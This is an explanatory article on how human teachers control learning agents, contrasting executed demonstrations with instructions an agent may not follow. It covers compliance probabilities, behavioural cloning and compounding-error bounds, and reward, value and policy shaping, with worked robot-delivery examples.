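# Human control over a learning agent's actions: demonstrations that execute and instructions the agent may refuse

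## Who decides which action is taken

A learning agent is a system, such as a robot, a vehicle or a computer program, that chooses actions and changes its behaviour with experience. Methods of teaching these agents differ in who decides what the agent does next. A teacher can carry out the task through the agent, as when an operator steers a robot with a joystick, and the robot then makes whatever movement the operator chooses. A teacher can also tell the agent what to do, but the agent then has to turn the message into an action and, depending on its design, may do something else. This difference affects how hard the teacher has to work, how much the agent learns about the task, and what happens when either the teacher or the agent is mistaken.

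### A robot at a junction

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building and comes to a junction where it can turn left, turn right or wait. On past deliveries the left corridor has usually been quicker. A member of staff who is teaching the robot wants it to go right, perhaps because the lift at the end of the left corridor broke down this morning.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, usually models this situation as a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021), a survey of ways to teach such agents, uses this model. A state is the situation in which the agent has to choose. The robot's state might consist of its position, its battery charge and what its camera shows. An action is something the agent can do in that state. After each action, the agent enters a new state, with probabilities that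 depend on the environment, and receives a reward, a number that is higher the better things went. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones.

The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, written as a probability for every action. Its Q-value for an action in a given state is the total future reward that it expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

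$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here R(s,a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the agent expects from s′ onward. While an agent is still learning, its Q-values are estimates and can be badly wrong. The robot has no information that the lift is out of order.

Let its Q-values at the junction be 2 for left, 1 for right and 0 for waiting. An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would never find out whether another one had become better, so designers usually leave some room for exploration. One method, called ε-greedy, takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Another, the softmax rule, gives every action a probability that grows with its Q-value:

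$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

For the robot, e² is about 7.39, e¹ about 2.72 and e⁰ exactly 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67 for left, 0.24 for right and 0.09 for waiting, so if nobody intervenes, the robot does what the teacher wants about one time in four. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of the rule that first divides every Q-value by a constant called the temperature. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while 0.5 lowers the chance of a right turn to about 0.12 and 2 raises it to about 0.31.

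The agent learns by revising its Q-values. In Q-learning, a common method, it moves the old Q-value of the action just taken part of the way towards a new estimate, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. If the robot turns right, receives no reward, and arrives in a state where its best action is worth 4, a discount factor of 0.75 gives a new estimate of 3. With a learning rate of one half, the Q-value of right moves from 1 to 2. The next time the robot faces this choice, it is equally likely to turn left or right, with a probability of about 0.47 for each. The update does not depend on who chose the turn. SARSA, a closely related method, bases its new estimate on the action that the agent selects next instead of the best one available.

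### The signals a teacher can send

Najar and Chetouani first divide teaching signals by whether the teacher carries out the task. If the teacher does, the signal is a demonstration; they call everything else advice. Formally, a demonstration is a sequence of pairs, each a state and the action taken in it. In an executed demonstration, the teacher produces those pairs through the agent's own body or controls, by driving it remotely (teleoperation) or by moving its joints by hand (kinesthetic teaching). At the junction, the teacher takes the joystick and steers right. In other demonstrations, the agent does not move while the teacher performs the task. Zhang and colleagues describe a quadrotor, a small four-rotor drone, that learned to fly down a forest trail from pictures taken by cameras on a human hiker, each labelled with the direction in which the hiker walked.

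An instruction is a message that names the action or goal the teacher wants. It may be low-level ("right") or high-level ("take this to the post room"). With a high-level instruction, the agent works out the turns itself. Najar and Chetouani also distinguish contextual instructions, which apply to the state in which the teacher gives them, from general ones, which the teacher can write beforehand as rules such as "if the lift is out of order, go right". With a general rule, the teacher does not have to speak at the right moment, but must foresee the situations that matter and know what the robot can sense.

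Guidance in the narrow sense limits the agent to a subset of its actions. If the teacher rules out turning left and the robot applies the softmax rule to the two remaining actions, it turns right with probability 0.73 and waits with probability 0.27. An instruction is then the special case in which the subset contains only one action.

Evaluative feedback is a judgement of what the agent has just done, such as a number between −1 and 1, a button press for "good" or "bad", or a word of praise. A robot that hears "bad" after a left turn can conclude that left was wrong, but not whether it should have turned right or waited. A correction supplies this missing information. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally defines a correction as a change the teacher makes to a flawed stretch of behaviour that improves it. The teacher can do this by naming a better action or by pushing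 the robot. A named action comes after the event and applies to a state the robot has already left, whereas a push, as in the physical corrections that *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes, changes the motion while it is under way. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) treats a correction as marking out a set of acceptable actions, rather than one exact action, and further corrections narrow the set.

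Najar and Chetouani place the ways an agent can learn on what they call the exploration-control spectrum. It runs from autonomous learning, in which the agent has only its reward function and must try things out, through evaluative feedback, corrections, guidance and instructions, to demonstrations. Further along the spectrum, the signal informs the agent more directly about the best policy, the agent has to explore less, and the outcome depends more on the teacher. According to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), corrections and demonstrations also convey more direct information about the policy than evaluations do and increase the reliance on human supervision. Teachers seem to favour more control. In experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal that Najar and Chetouani review, people who could only reward or punish an agent used the reward button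 to hint at what it should do next, and the agents learned markedly better once the teachers had a separate channel for guidance.

### Control of learning and control of execution

A single scale of control cannot capture all the differences between these methods because it combines two powers a teacher may have. Control of learning is the power to shape what the agent will do later, and control of execution is the power to decide which action it takes now. A correction that names "right" gives the robot more information than guidance that only rules out left, but guidance is closer to the controlling end of the scale because it arrives before the robot has moved and can still affect the move.

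Najar and Chetouani distinguish demonstrations from instructions by who controls the robot's actions. In a demonstration, the teacher both shapes the robot's learning and controls its actions. The teacher moves the robot, so it always carries out the action being communicated. An instruction can shape learning just as directly, but the robot "is still free to execute or not the communicated action". They add that steering with a joystick amounts to sending a continuous stream of contextual instructions, except that the robot executes every one.

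The compliance probability, the chance that the agent executes the instructed action, measures this difference. It is 1 for the joystick and can be anywhere from 0 to 1 for a spoken "right". A robot that ignored its teacher completely would still score 0.24 at this junction, because it turns right that often anyway.

| Signal | Who picks the executed action | Does the signal change later behaviour? |
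|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | The agent | Yes, if the agent learns from the judgement |
| Correction in words, afterwards | The agent | Yes, if the agent stores the better action |
| Correction by hand, during the motion | The teacher, from the push onward | Yes, if the agent trains on the changed motion |
| Guidance to a subset | The agent, within the teacher's limits | Indirectly, through the results of the action |
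| Instruction | The agent, which may do otherwise | Yes, if the agent stores it; if not, only through the results of following it |
| Executed demonstration | The teacher | Yes, if the agent trains on the recording |

The conditions in the last column matter. If someone pushes a robot down the right-hand corridor every day with its learning switched off, it will be no more likely to go that way on its own. Controlling execution therefore does not guarantee control of learning. Najar and Chetouani's claim that the demonstrator controls both holds only when the system learns from the demonstration and also executes it. The hiker on the forest trail, for example, influenced what the drone would do later but did not control any of its movements while demonstrating.

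Najar and Chetouani's claim about instructions also needs qualifying, because whether a robot is free to disregard an instruction depends on its program. Some of the systems in their survey let a teacher's guidance reduce the set of actions the agent can perform, and if only one action is left, the robot must follow a spoken instruction just as it would a joystick. Other systems weigh the instruction against the agent's own preference. An instruction can therefore leave room for the agent's own choice, as Najar and Chetouani identified, but a designer may remove it. Even where the agent has a choice, a robot that goes left after hearing "right" has not necessarily refused. It may have misheard, or the softmax draw may have selected left by chance. Refusal is a deliberate choice not to execute an instruction that the agent has understood and could carry out.

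Many classifications of human feedback leave out who carries out the action. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted feedback along nine dimensions, including its intent, its level of detail and whether it concerns behaviour the teacher has observed. It groups action advice, demonstrations, and physical and verbal corrections under the intent "instruct", and none of its dimensions covers who executes the action. This is reasonable for modelling what people prefer, because a right turn is the same evidence whoever made it. It is less reasonable for a robot in a corridor with people in it, where who controls the robot can affect their safety.

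### Agents that could be told

Machines that could be instructed were proposed before there was a way for them to refuse. John McCarthy proposed a program called the Advice Taker at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. The printed version, *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), observes that people instruct computers mainly with commands, but instruct one another mainly by describing the situation and adding a few statements of what they want. McCarthy wanted a program that could take the second kind of instruction, so that a user could improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it". In his example, the program starts from facts about desks, cars and roads, and the statement that the user wants to be at the airport, and deduces the command to walk to the car. It would then obey. The user did not choose the action directly, but the program could not reject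 a command it had deduced. McCarthy had not yet written the program, and a progress report from MIT by McCarthy and Minsky describes it as work under way. Later systems that did run were obedient in a similar sense. Huffman and Laird's *Flexibly Instructable Agents* describes Instructo-Soar, a simulated robot of the 1990s that learned new tasks from typed English. When it received a command, it either knew the action and performed it, knew the action but not how to perform it in the present situation, or did not know the action. In the last two cases it asked for further instruction. None of these cases covered an agent that knew the action, could perform it and judged it a bad idea, and Huffman and Laird listed coping with incorrect knowledge among the things their agent could not yet do. Unlike these systems, an agent with its own Q-values can compare an instruction with its own estimates.

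### What each arrangement might cost

Najar and Chetouani expect demonstrations to put more load on the teacher than instructions do. A demonstrator has to carry out the task and concentrate until it is finished, while an instructor can speak occasionally. They add that people with limited mobility may be unable to demonstrate but still able to give instructions. Their argument rests on what each activity involves, without measurements, and may not always hold. A teacher who has to watch the robot all day to say "right" at the proper moment may work as hard as one who drives it.

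The second trade-off concerns bandwidth, or how much the teacher can convey about the wanted behaviour in a given time. A joystick transmits speed, timing and path continuously, and Najar and Chetouani think it is better suited to fast-changing tasks, since an instruction takes time to give. But a joystick can transmit only what its controls allow, while a single sentence can name a goal that takes the agent through twenty junctions.

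The robot's freedom to decline is the hardest of the three to evaluate, because its value depends on whether the robot or the teacher is right. When the lift is out of order, a robot that prefers its own Q-values goes the wrong way two times in three, and the teacher would do better with the joystick. But if an engineer repaired the lift an hour ago and the teacher has not heard, every turn the teacher forces to the right is a detour. If the robot trains on the recording, it will keep making that detour after the teacher has gone home.

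## How a demonstration sets the agent's actions

The teacher decides every movement the robot makes during an executed demonstration, and afterwards influences the robot only through what it learned from the recording. Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues (2020) recommend teaching by demonstration when people can perform the ideal behaviour but cannot easily script it or define it as something to optimise. Putting a parcel on a crowded shelf is one such task. Suppose the delivery robot has an arm and a member of staff wants to teach it this task.

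### Moving the arm and recording the movement

In kinesthetic teaching, the teacher takes hold of the arm and moves it through the task. An ordinary robot arm would resist or, with its motors off, drop. Calinon (2019), in *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)*, describes the usual remedy, in which the motors produce just enough force to cancel the arm's weight, and in some systems its inertia and friction too, so that the teacher can move it freely. The robot records the movement with its own joint sensors. The teacher can demonstrate only movements that the robot's body allows, and Chernova and Thomaz, in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, add that the teacher learns the arm's limits by feeling them. The main drawback is that a person can guide only a few joints at a time, so, according to Calinon, the method mostly suits tasks without very fast movements.

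In teleoperation, the teacher drives the robot with a joystick, a screen interface or an exoskeleton (a wearable frame that transfers the wearer's limb movements to the robot). Some of these devices also give the operator sensory feedback, so that it feels almost like doing the task in person. Chernova and Thomaz list robots taught this way to fly a helicopter, kick a football and assemble parts, but they warn that a humanoid with many joints is hard to drive.

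Both interfaces produce a demonstration made of state-action pairs. The program records a pair many times a second, and the state might be the joint angles and a camera picture. At ten pairs a second, a ten-second placement yields 100 pairs. With a joystick, the action is the command sent to the motors. When the teacher moves the arm by hand, the teacher supplies the force and there is no such command, so the designer has to construct an action, for example by using the next recorded joint position. The camera picture will probably also show the teacher's arm, which will be absent when the robot works alone.

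During a demonstration, the teacher has almost complete control of execution, within the machine's limits. If the teacher asks for more speed than the arm can manage, the arm moves at its top speed. This is not a refusal, because the arm cannot move any faster.

Chernova and Thomaz also describe shadowing, in which the robot tracks the teacher's movements and copies them while recording through its own sensors. In one system, the teacher wears a motion-capture suit that sets the robot's pose. The teacher still determines the movement, but through a tracking program, and any tracking error appears in both the robot's movement and the recording.

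### Fitting a policy to the recording

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from such a recording, treats it as a set of questions with known answers. Each state is a question, and the teacher's action is the answer. Training looks for the policy whose answers agree best with the teacher's, averaged over all N recorded pairs:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\pi, s_i, a_i)$$

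Here Π is the set of policies the designer will consider, such as all possible settings of a given neural network, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the policy's answer in state s_i departs from the recorded action a_i. For the basic version, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the policy picks a different action and 0 if it picks the same one. Many designers instead use the logarithmic loss, −ln π(a_i | s_i), which depends on the probability the policy gave the teacher's action. At the corridor junction, the robot's own policy gave the right turn a probability of 0.24, so the loss was about 1.4. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1. For actions that are quantities, such as a steering angle, a common choice is the squared difference between the policy's number and the teacher's.

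The formula contains no reward, so a cloned policy learns what the teacher did but not whether the parcel ended up safely on the shelf. Foster and colleagues therefore let the expert be any policy, good or bad, and measure success by how close the learner comes to it.

The choice of loss can strongly affect which action the policy learns. Suppose a trolley stands in the corridor, and the teacher steers 20 degrees to the left of it in half of the recordings and 20 degrees to the right in the other half. If the policy can output only one angle for that state, the angle with the smallest average squared error is zero, which steers the agent straight into the trolley. Policies that can represent several strategies avoid this, which is the usual argument for the more elaborate policy models that robot researchers now use.

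Variation between recordings can also be informative. Calinon gives the example that dropping a bouillon cube into a pot takes less precision than dropping a sugar cube into a cup. If the teacher's hand ends up in a slightly different place each time over the pot but always in the same place over the cup, a learner that takes account of the spread can work out which movements must be precise. Plain behavioural cloning with a squared loss learns only the average. Calinon also describes methods that record the movement relative to several reference points, such as the robot's body and the object, so that the robot can adapt the movement when someone moves the object.

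### Demonstrations the agent only watches

*A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) categorises ways of gathering examples, ranging from teleoperation to imitation. In imitation, the teacher might put the parcel on the shelf by hand while the robot's camera records the scene. The teacher can then shape what the robot learns only if the robot can translate the recording into actions it can perform.

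Translating a teacher's demonstration into the robot's own actions is known as the correspondence problem. Chernova and Thomaz trace it to the fact that a camera does not register changes in a scene as a human eye does, and a gripper does not apply force as a hand does. The robot therefore has to infer the teacher's states and actions and map them onto its own, and what it learns can be no better than that mapping. *Correspondence Mapping Induced State and Action Metrics for Robotic Imitation* (Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, 2007) represents the bodily part of the mapping as a matrix that links the joints of one body to those of another. One human joint may correspond to several robot joints, or several to one, and the mapping can also be a mirror image. If the teacher demonstrates by moving the robot, most of the problem disappears because the recorded actions are already the robot's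 own.

A teacher at the joystick may still see things that the camera doesn't. For example, a teacher who can see behind the shelf may steer around a pipe that is outside the camera's view. The recording then contains a swerve with no visible cause, and no policy that uses only the camera can determine when to swerve.

A robot can also use a demonstration to guide its own exploration instead of copying it. In *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills*, Nguyen and Oudeyer (2013) taught a six-joint robot arm to cast a float on a flexible fishing line so that it landed at chosen points on the water. Each cast was described by 25 numbers. Random casts rarely reached some parts of the water, so a person showed the robot casts that landed there, and the robot then tried its own variations of them. Nguyen and Oudeyer argue that because the demonstrations only steer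 exploration, the robot can learn from a teacher of limited skill and become better than that teacher. A clone cannot improve this way because it never tries anything out.

### Why small errors compound

Behavioural cloning has a weakness that appears when the teacher lets go of the arm and the policy takes control. Training made the policy accurate in the states the teacher visited, but the policy's own actions now determine which states come next. If it moves the gripper two centimetres too far to the left, the arm may reach a position that appears in no recording. The policy has no example for that position, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and can take the arm still further from the demonstrated states.

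The result goes back to Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, who showed that the possible harm grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as follows. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the teacher's, averaged over the states the teacher visits. Let T be the number of steps, and let every step have a cost between 0 and 1. Then

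$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where J is the expected total cost of a run, π̂ is the cloned policy and π* is the teacher's.

The bound contains T² because the robot has T opportunities to make its first mistake, and in the worst case that mistake ruins up to T steps. Take T = 100, as in the ten-second placement, and ε = 0.001, so that the policy disagrees with the teacher once in a thousand recorded states. If one mistake never led to others, the robot would make 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes per run on average. The bound allows up to 100² × 0.001 = 10.

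Where the cost falls between those two figures depends largely on when the mistakes happen. Suppose the chance of a first mistake is 0.001 at every step and the robot never recovers from one. About 9.5 per cent of 100-step runs then go wrong, on average around the middle, and the expected number of ruined steps is about 4.9. It reaches 10 only if the mistakes come at the worst possible time, the first step. Since ε is an average over all the steps, a policy that is perfect after the first step can still have a one in ten chance of getting that step wrong. One run in ten then loses all 100 steps, and the other nine are flawless. Ross and colleagues report an example by Ross and Bagnell with the same structure, in which the quadratic cost occurs, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

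The bound also rises quickly with task length. For a 200-step placement with the same ε, it is 40, four times as high.

Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most uTε if the teacher can recover from any mistake, meaning that a single wrong action followed by expert control adds at most u to the total cost. With u = 5, this bound would be 0.5 in the example. However, ε must here be the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches, which a recording of the teacher's own runs does not measure. Someone has to supply the right action in those states, and methods such as DAgger ask the teacher to do this.

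### How far to trust the bound

Foster and colleagues argue that the quadratic bound makes behavioural cloning look worse than it is. In the usual analysis, the error rate ε falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. Longer runs don't make it fall any faster, because the steps within a run depend on each other. The compounding bound then multiplies ε by T², so a task twice as long would need four times as many demonstrations for the same accuracy.

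Foster and colleagues' improvement comes from the logarithmic loss. The sum of −ln π(a | s) over all the steps of a run is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy would make every one of the teacher's choices. A policy with a low total loss is therefore likely to match the teacher for the whole run. If it does so in 99 runs out of 100, only one run in 100 can go wrong, however long the runs are. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations required need not grow with the length of a run if the total reward has a fixed maximum, and grows only in proportion to length if reward can add up at every step.

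They tested the case of a fixed maximum by training policies to imitate an expert program on a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, over tasks of varying length. The gap between imitator and expert did not grow with task length, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly.

These results depend on assumptions that a human teacher may not satisfy. The set of policies must include the teacher's own, the policy must be the same at every step, and the teacher must always do the same thing in the same state. Foster and colleagues show that if the teacher's choices vary, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, although growth becomes linear again under a condition similar to the ability to recover. The teacher who sees a pipe hidden from the camera violates the first assumption.

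For robots with continuous actions, the bound can be misleading in the other direction. If the teacher turned the gripper by 30 degrees and the policy turns it by 30.01, the 0-1 loss counts a mistake. A policy that outputs real numbers will almost never match the teacher exactly, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is about T², more than the T steps a robot could possibly lose. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) therefore measure how much the actions differ, and find that the error in use can be exponentially larger than the error on the teacher's recordings. For example, if a deviation of a tenth of a millimetre grew by 10 per cent at every step, it would reach about 1.4 metres after 100 steps. If the robot instead added a tenth of a millimetre at each step, it would end up one centimetre out.

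Simchowitz and colleagues prove this even for stable systems, in which the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast if nobody interferes. They consider two possible systems, each with its own expert. The learner cannot work out from the recordings which system it is in. Each expert's policy keeps its own system steady but would make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate either expert poorly. A learner that imitates well therefore destabilises one of the systems, and small errors then grow. The result covers any method that learns only from the recordings, provided the resulting policy is smooth and any randomness in it is the same in every state. For systems that are unstable to begin with, such as a broom balanced on a fingertip, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth of errors in the worst case.

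They also identify ways to avoid this problem in stable systems. One is action chunking, in which the policy chooses a short sequence of actions and the robot executes all of it before taking a new observation. Another is a diffusion policy, which generates actions by refining random noise step by step, and whose randomness can differ from state to state. They compared these methods in a simulated system they built to be difficult. Ordinary behavioural cloning with a squared loss drifted badly. A diffusion policy that chose one action at a time did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. A controller that did nothing and one that applied random inputs began with larger errors but ended up better than every learned policy, because their errors did not accumulate.

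This was one simulated system, chosen to be hard, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary robots get into such trouble. It does give a reason to use chunking and diffusion policies, both already popular in robot learning, even when the demonstrations all follow one strategy. Chunking has a drawback when people are nearby, however, because a robot that takes ten actions a second and commits to eight at a time acts on old information for most of a second.

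The remaining remedy is to change how the teacher demonstrates the task. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behavioural cloning limits how much errors compound if the expert's runs are spread out enough around the usual path and the expert's own control is stabilising. On this account, a teacher who places the parcel in exactly the same way fifty times gives a worse lesson than one whose movements vary and who corrects them.

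### Showing a task and doing it

The work described so far treats the teacher as someone who simply performs the task while a machine records it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 60 participants each, to test whether people who mean to teach act differently from people who merely perform the task.

In one experiment, participants moved across a grid to one of three possible goals, knowing where it was. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal. For the others, the bonus depended on how well a partner, who did not know the goal, did on the task after seeing their moves. For some goals, one of the short routes also looked like the start of a route to a different goal, while another did not. Over three trials, participants who were showing a partner the goal took the clearer route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for those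 who were only doing the task.

Ho and colleagues explain this with a model in which the teacher thinks about what an observer would conclude. The observer sees a route j and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each possible goal or reward R is. The teacher then favours the routes that make the true one most probable. If b_j is the probability that the observer gives to the true goal or reward after seeing route j, the teacher picks that route with probability

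$$\frac{b_j^{\alpha}}{\sum_k b_k^{\alpha}}$$

where the sum runs over all the routes the teacher could take. The number α sets how strongly the teacher prefers the more informative routes. Suppose that someone is driving the delivery robot to the post room and can use a north or a south corridor of equal length. People who are going to the post room use each half the time, but people who are going to the kitchen take the north corridor nine times out of ten. An observer who thinks both destinations equally likely and sees the robot go north gives the post room a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.36. If it goes south, the figure is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), about 0.83. A teacher with α = 1 would choose the south corridor 70 per cent of the time, and one with α = 2 about 84 per cent. Somebody who was not trying to teach would choose it half the time.

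The other experiment used a grid of coloured tiles, in which each of three colours could be safe or carry a points penalty, and the teacher knew which. People who were showing the task took detours to cross several safe colours, and sometimes looped back and forth over them. On average, they returned to an already visited square 1.38 times, against 0.10 times for people who were doing the task. The two groups still earned about the same number of points.

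Ho and colleagues then gave the participants' routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which tries to infer the reward function behind somebody's behaviour. It came closer to the true rewards when it learned from showing, even though it was not designed for demonstrations meant to teach. That is encouraging for methods that infer goals. Ho and colleagues did not test behavioural cloning, which copies actions without inferring their purpose, so a clone would presumably learn to repeat the loops that participants made over the safe tiles in order to teach. The participants were also addressing another person on a small grid, and people may teach a robot arm differently. Still, an engineer who collects demonstrations should probably decide which kind of learner will use them before telling the teachers what to do.

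### Robot models and language models

Behavioural cloning is still the most widely used way to learn from recorded demonstrations, partly because having an expert on call during training can be expensive or impossible. The scale and the models have changed, however. In 2019, Calinon described a field in which a robot had to learn from the few demonstrations that a user would put up with giving. The robot models that Simchowitz and colleagues cite as recent successes of imitation include large ones, often with diffusion policies and chunked actions. More recordings can lower ε, and recordings from many operators may give the spread that their theorem calls for, but neither puts the teacher back in control once the robot is working.

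Supervised fine-tuning of language models is also a form of learning from demonstration. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the request plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. A person writes a good answer to a request, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of that answer, usually by minimizing the logarithmic loss. If the model gives the tokens of a three-token answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the losses are about 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11. They add up to about 1.02, which is minus the natural logarithm of 0.36, the probability that the model would have written the whole answer by itself.

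The model does not choose any tokens during this process. At each step, it predicts the next token from the words the person wrote, and training continues with the person's next word even if the model ranked a different token highest. The teacher therefore controls learning, as with the hiker whose pictures trained the drone, and the question of who controls execution does not arise because the model executes nothing. Most of the correspondence problem is also absent, since the model can produce every token the person wrote. A difference in what the person and the model can see may remain. If the person looked up a fact that is not in the request, the model learns to state such facts without looking them up.

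Once in use, the model continues from its own words, and mistakes can compound. Ross and colleagues report a calculation for a sequence predictor that is also trained on the correct previous output at each step. In that example, one wrong output makes all the following ones wrong until another mistake reverses the error. With an error rate of 0.001 and a length of 100, the expected number of wrong outputs is about 4.7, close to the 4.9 of the robot that never recovers. Mistakes in text usually do less damage, because a writer can go on sensibly after an odd word. In simplified experiments with language generation, Foster and colleagues found that the imitator's performance depended little on length, though the pattern was less clear than in the walking and game tasks. Their strongest guarantees don't cover human-written answers, because two people, or the same person on two days, will answer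 the same request differently.

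## How an instruction enters the agent's decision

When the delivery robot hears the word "right", its program has to interpret the word and combine it with the robot's own preference for the left corridor, whereas a joystick command goes straight to the motors. Najar and Chetouani describe this process with a framework from about 1980. The agent receives the advice, converts it into an internal representation, puts that into a usable form, adds it to its knowledge, and judges its value. Designers often merge the last three steps into one, which Najar and Chetouani call shaping.

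In a merged system, a formula with constants chosen by a designer gives the instructed action some probability. The robot does not accept or reject the instruction in a separate step. For most learning agents of this kind, the freedom to refuse is the probability of choosing a different action.

### Working out what the signal means

A programmer usually fixes the meaning of each signal in advance, so that the word "right" triggers the right-turn action. This requires programming skill for every new task and prevents teachers from using their own signals. Najar and Chetouani review several alternatives. A designer can train an interpreter on sentences that people have annotated with commands, but this requires many such sentences. Recording the task first and asking people to describe the recordings afterwards takes less effort. The robot can also use its rewards to learn which interpretation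 of a signal leads to good results.

*Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) presents a method of this last kind for gestures whose meaning the robot does not know. The robot keeps a probability for each action given each gesture, just as its policy has a probability for each action given each state. Whenever the robot changes its preference for an action in a state where it has seen a gesture, it changes its preference for that action given that gesture by the same amount.

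Suppose the teacher points with an outstretched arm at three different junctions, and at each one a right turn works out well and raises the robot's preference for right at that junction from 0 to 0.5. If the other two preferences stay at 0, the softmax rule gives a right turn a probability of 0.45 at each junction. All three increases are also added to the gesture's preference for right, which reaches 1.5 and gives a probability of 0.69. The robot therefore already favors a right turn when the teacher makes the same gesture at a fourth junction.

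The method works less well when a state has several equally good actions. In one simulated maze, the robot could settle on a different route that was as short as the teacher's, and then learn the wrong meaning for the teacher's signals. The robot also counts how often it has seen each gesture in each state and uses the most frequent one, so the teacher does not have to repeat an instruction and a single misread gesture does little harm.

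### Rewarding the agent for complying

Once the robot has interpreted an instruction, the instruction can influence its rewards, values, policy or final decision. Najar and Chetouani call these options reward shaping, value shaping, policy shaping and decision biasing.

Let H(s,a) be 1 for the action the teacher named and 0 for every other action, and let β be a number that sets how much the instruction counts. Reward shaping adds a bonus to the reward:

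$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \beta H(s,a)$$

With β = 1, the word "right" has no effect on the coming turn because the bonus arrives only after the action. The robot still turns right with probability 0.24. If it does turn right and the trip goes as in the earlier example, the new estimate is 4 instead of 3, and the Q-value of right rises from 1 to 2.5 rather than to 2. On its next visit, the robot turns right with probability 0.59, compared with 0.47 without the bonus.

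The bonus also affects more than the turn the teacher intended. Q-learning values the move that leads to the junction by the best action available there, so the bonus raises the value of that move too. This gives the robot some reason to return to the junction even when it has no parcel to deliver.

### Raising the value of the instructed action

A person who says "right" has presumably already thought about the rest of the trip. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, make this argument about human approval, which they think resembles a Q-value more than a reward because the trainer is judging an action with its long-term effects in mind. On this view, the bonus should go directly onto the Q-value:

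$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \beta H(s,a)$$

At the junction, β = 1 raises the value of right from 1 to 2, equal to the value of left, and the softmax rule gives a probability of about 0.47 that the agent complies. With β = 3, the value of right is 4 and the probability is about 0.87.

The effect of β depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Suppose the robot is ε-greedy and picks one of the three actions at random one time in ten. It turns right with probability 0.03 if the bonus is below 1, because left still ranks higher, and with probability 0.93 if the bonus is above 1. Adjusting β therefore changes the robot's behavior only when it moves the bonus across 1.

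Instructions that a teacher writes beforehand can enter the agent's decision in the same way. Some systems that Najar and Chetouani review accept rules such as "if this condition holds, the value of this action is at least 1" or "if this condition holds, prefer this action to that one". Another system raises or lowers an action's value by a constant whenever a rule for or against it applies.

A value bonus can also affect learning. Knox and Stone distinguish Q augmentation, which uses the boosted value both to choose actions and to learn, from action biasing, which uses it only to choose. Suppose β = 3 and the robot turns right and arrives, as before, at a new estimate of 3. Under action biasing, the robot compares 3 with its own estimate of 1 and raises that estimate to 2, so its probability of complying next time rises to 0.95. Under Q augmentation, it compares 3 with the boosted value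 of 4 and lowers its own estimate to 0.5, so the probability falls to 0.80. If the trip always goes this way under Q augmentation, the boosted value settles at 3 and the probability of complying at about 0.71.

With Q augmentation, experience gradually cancels the instruction, so bad advice loses its effect. With action biasing, the bonus stays until the designer reduces it. Knox and Stone shrank its weight, β, by a fixed factor after every run of the task.

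### Changing the policy or only the choice

Another family of methods leaves rewards and values alone and combines the robot's policy with the teacher's wishes at the moment of choice. Control sharing is the simplest of these. With probability β the robot takes the teacher's action, and otherwise it follows its own policy. For an instructed action a, the compliance probability is

$$\beta + (1-\beta)\,\pi(s,a)$$

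With β = 0.8, this gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.24, or about 0.85.

The designer can also model the teacher as a probability for each action and multiply these probabilities by the robot's policy. If the model gives 0.9 to right and 0.05 to each of the other actions, the products are 0.22 for right, 0.033 for left and 0.0045 for waiting. Dividing by their sum gives right a probability of about 0.85.

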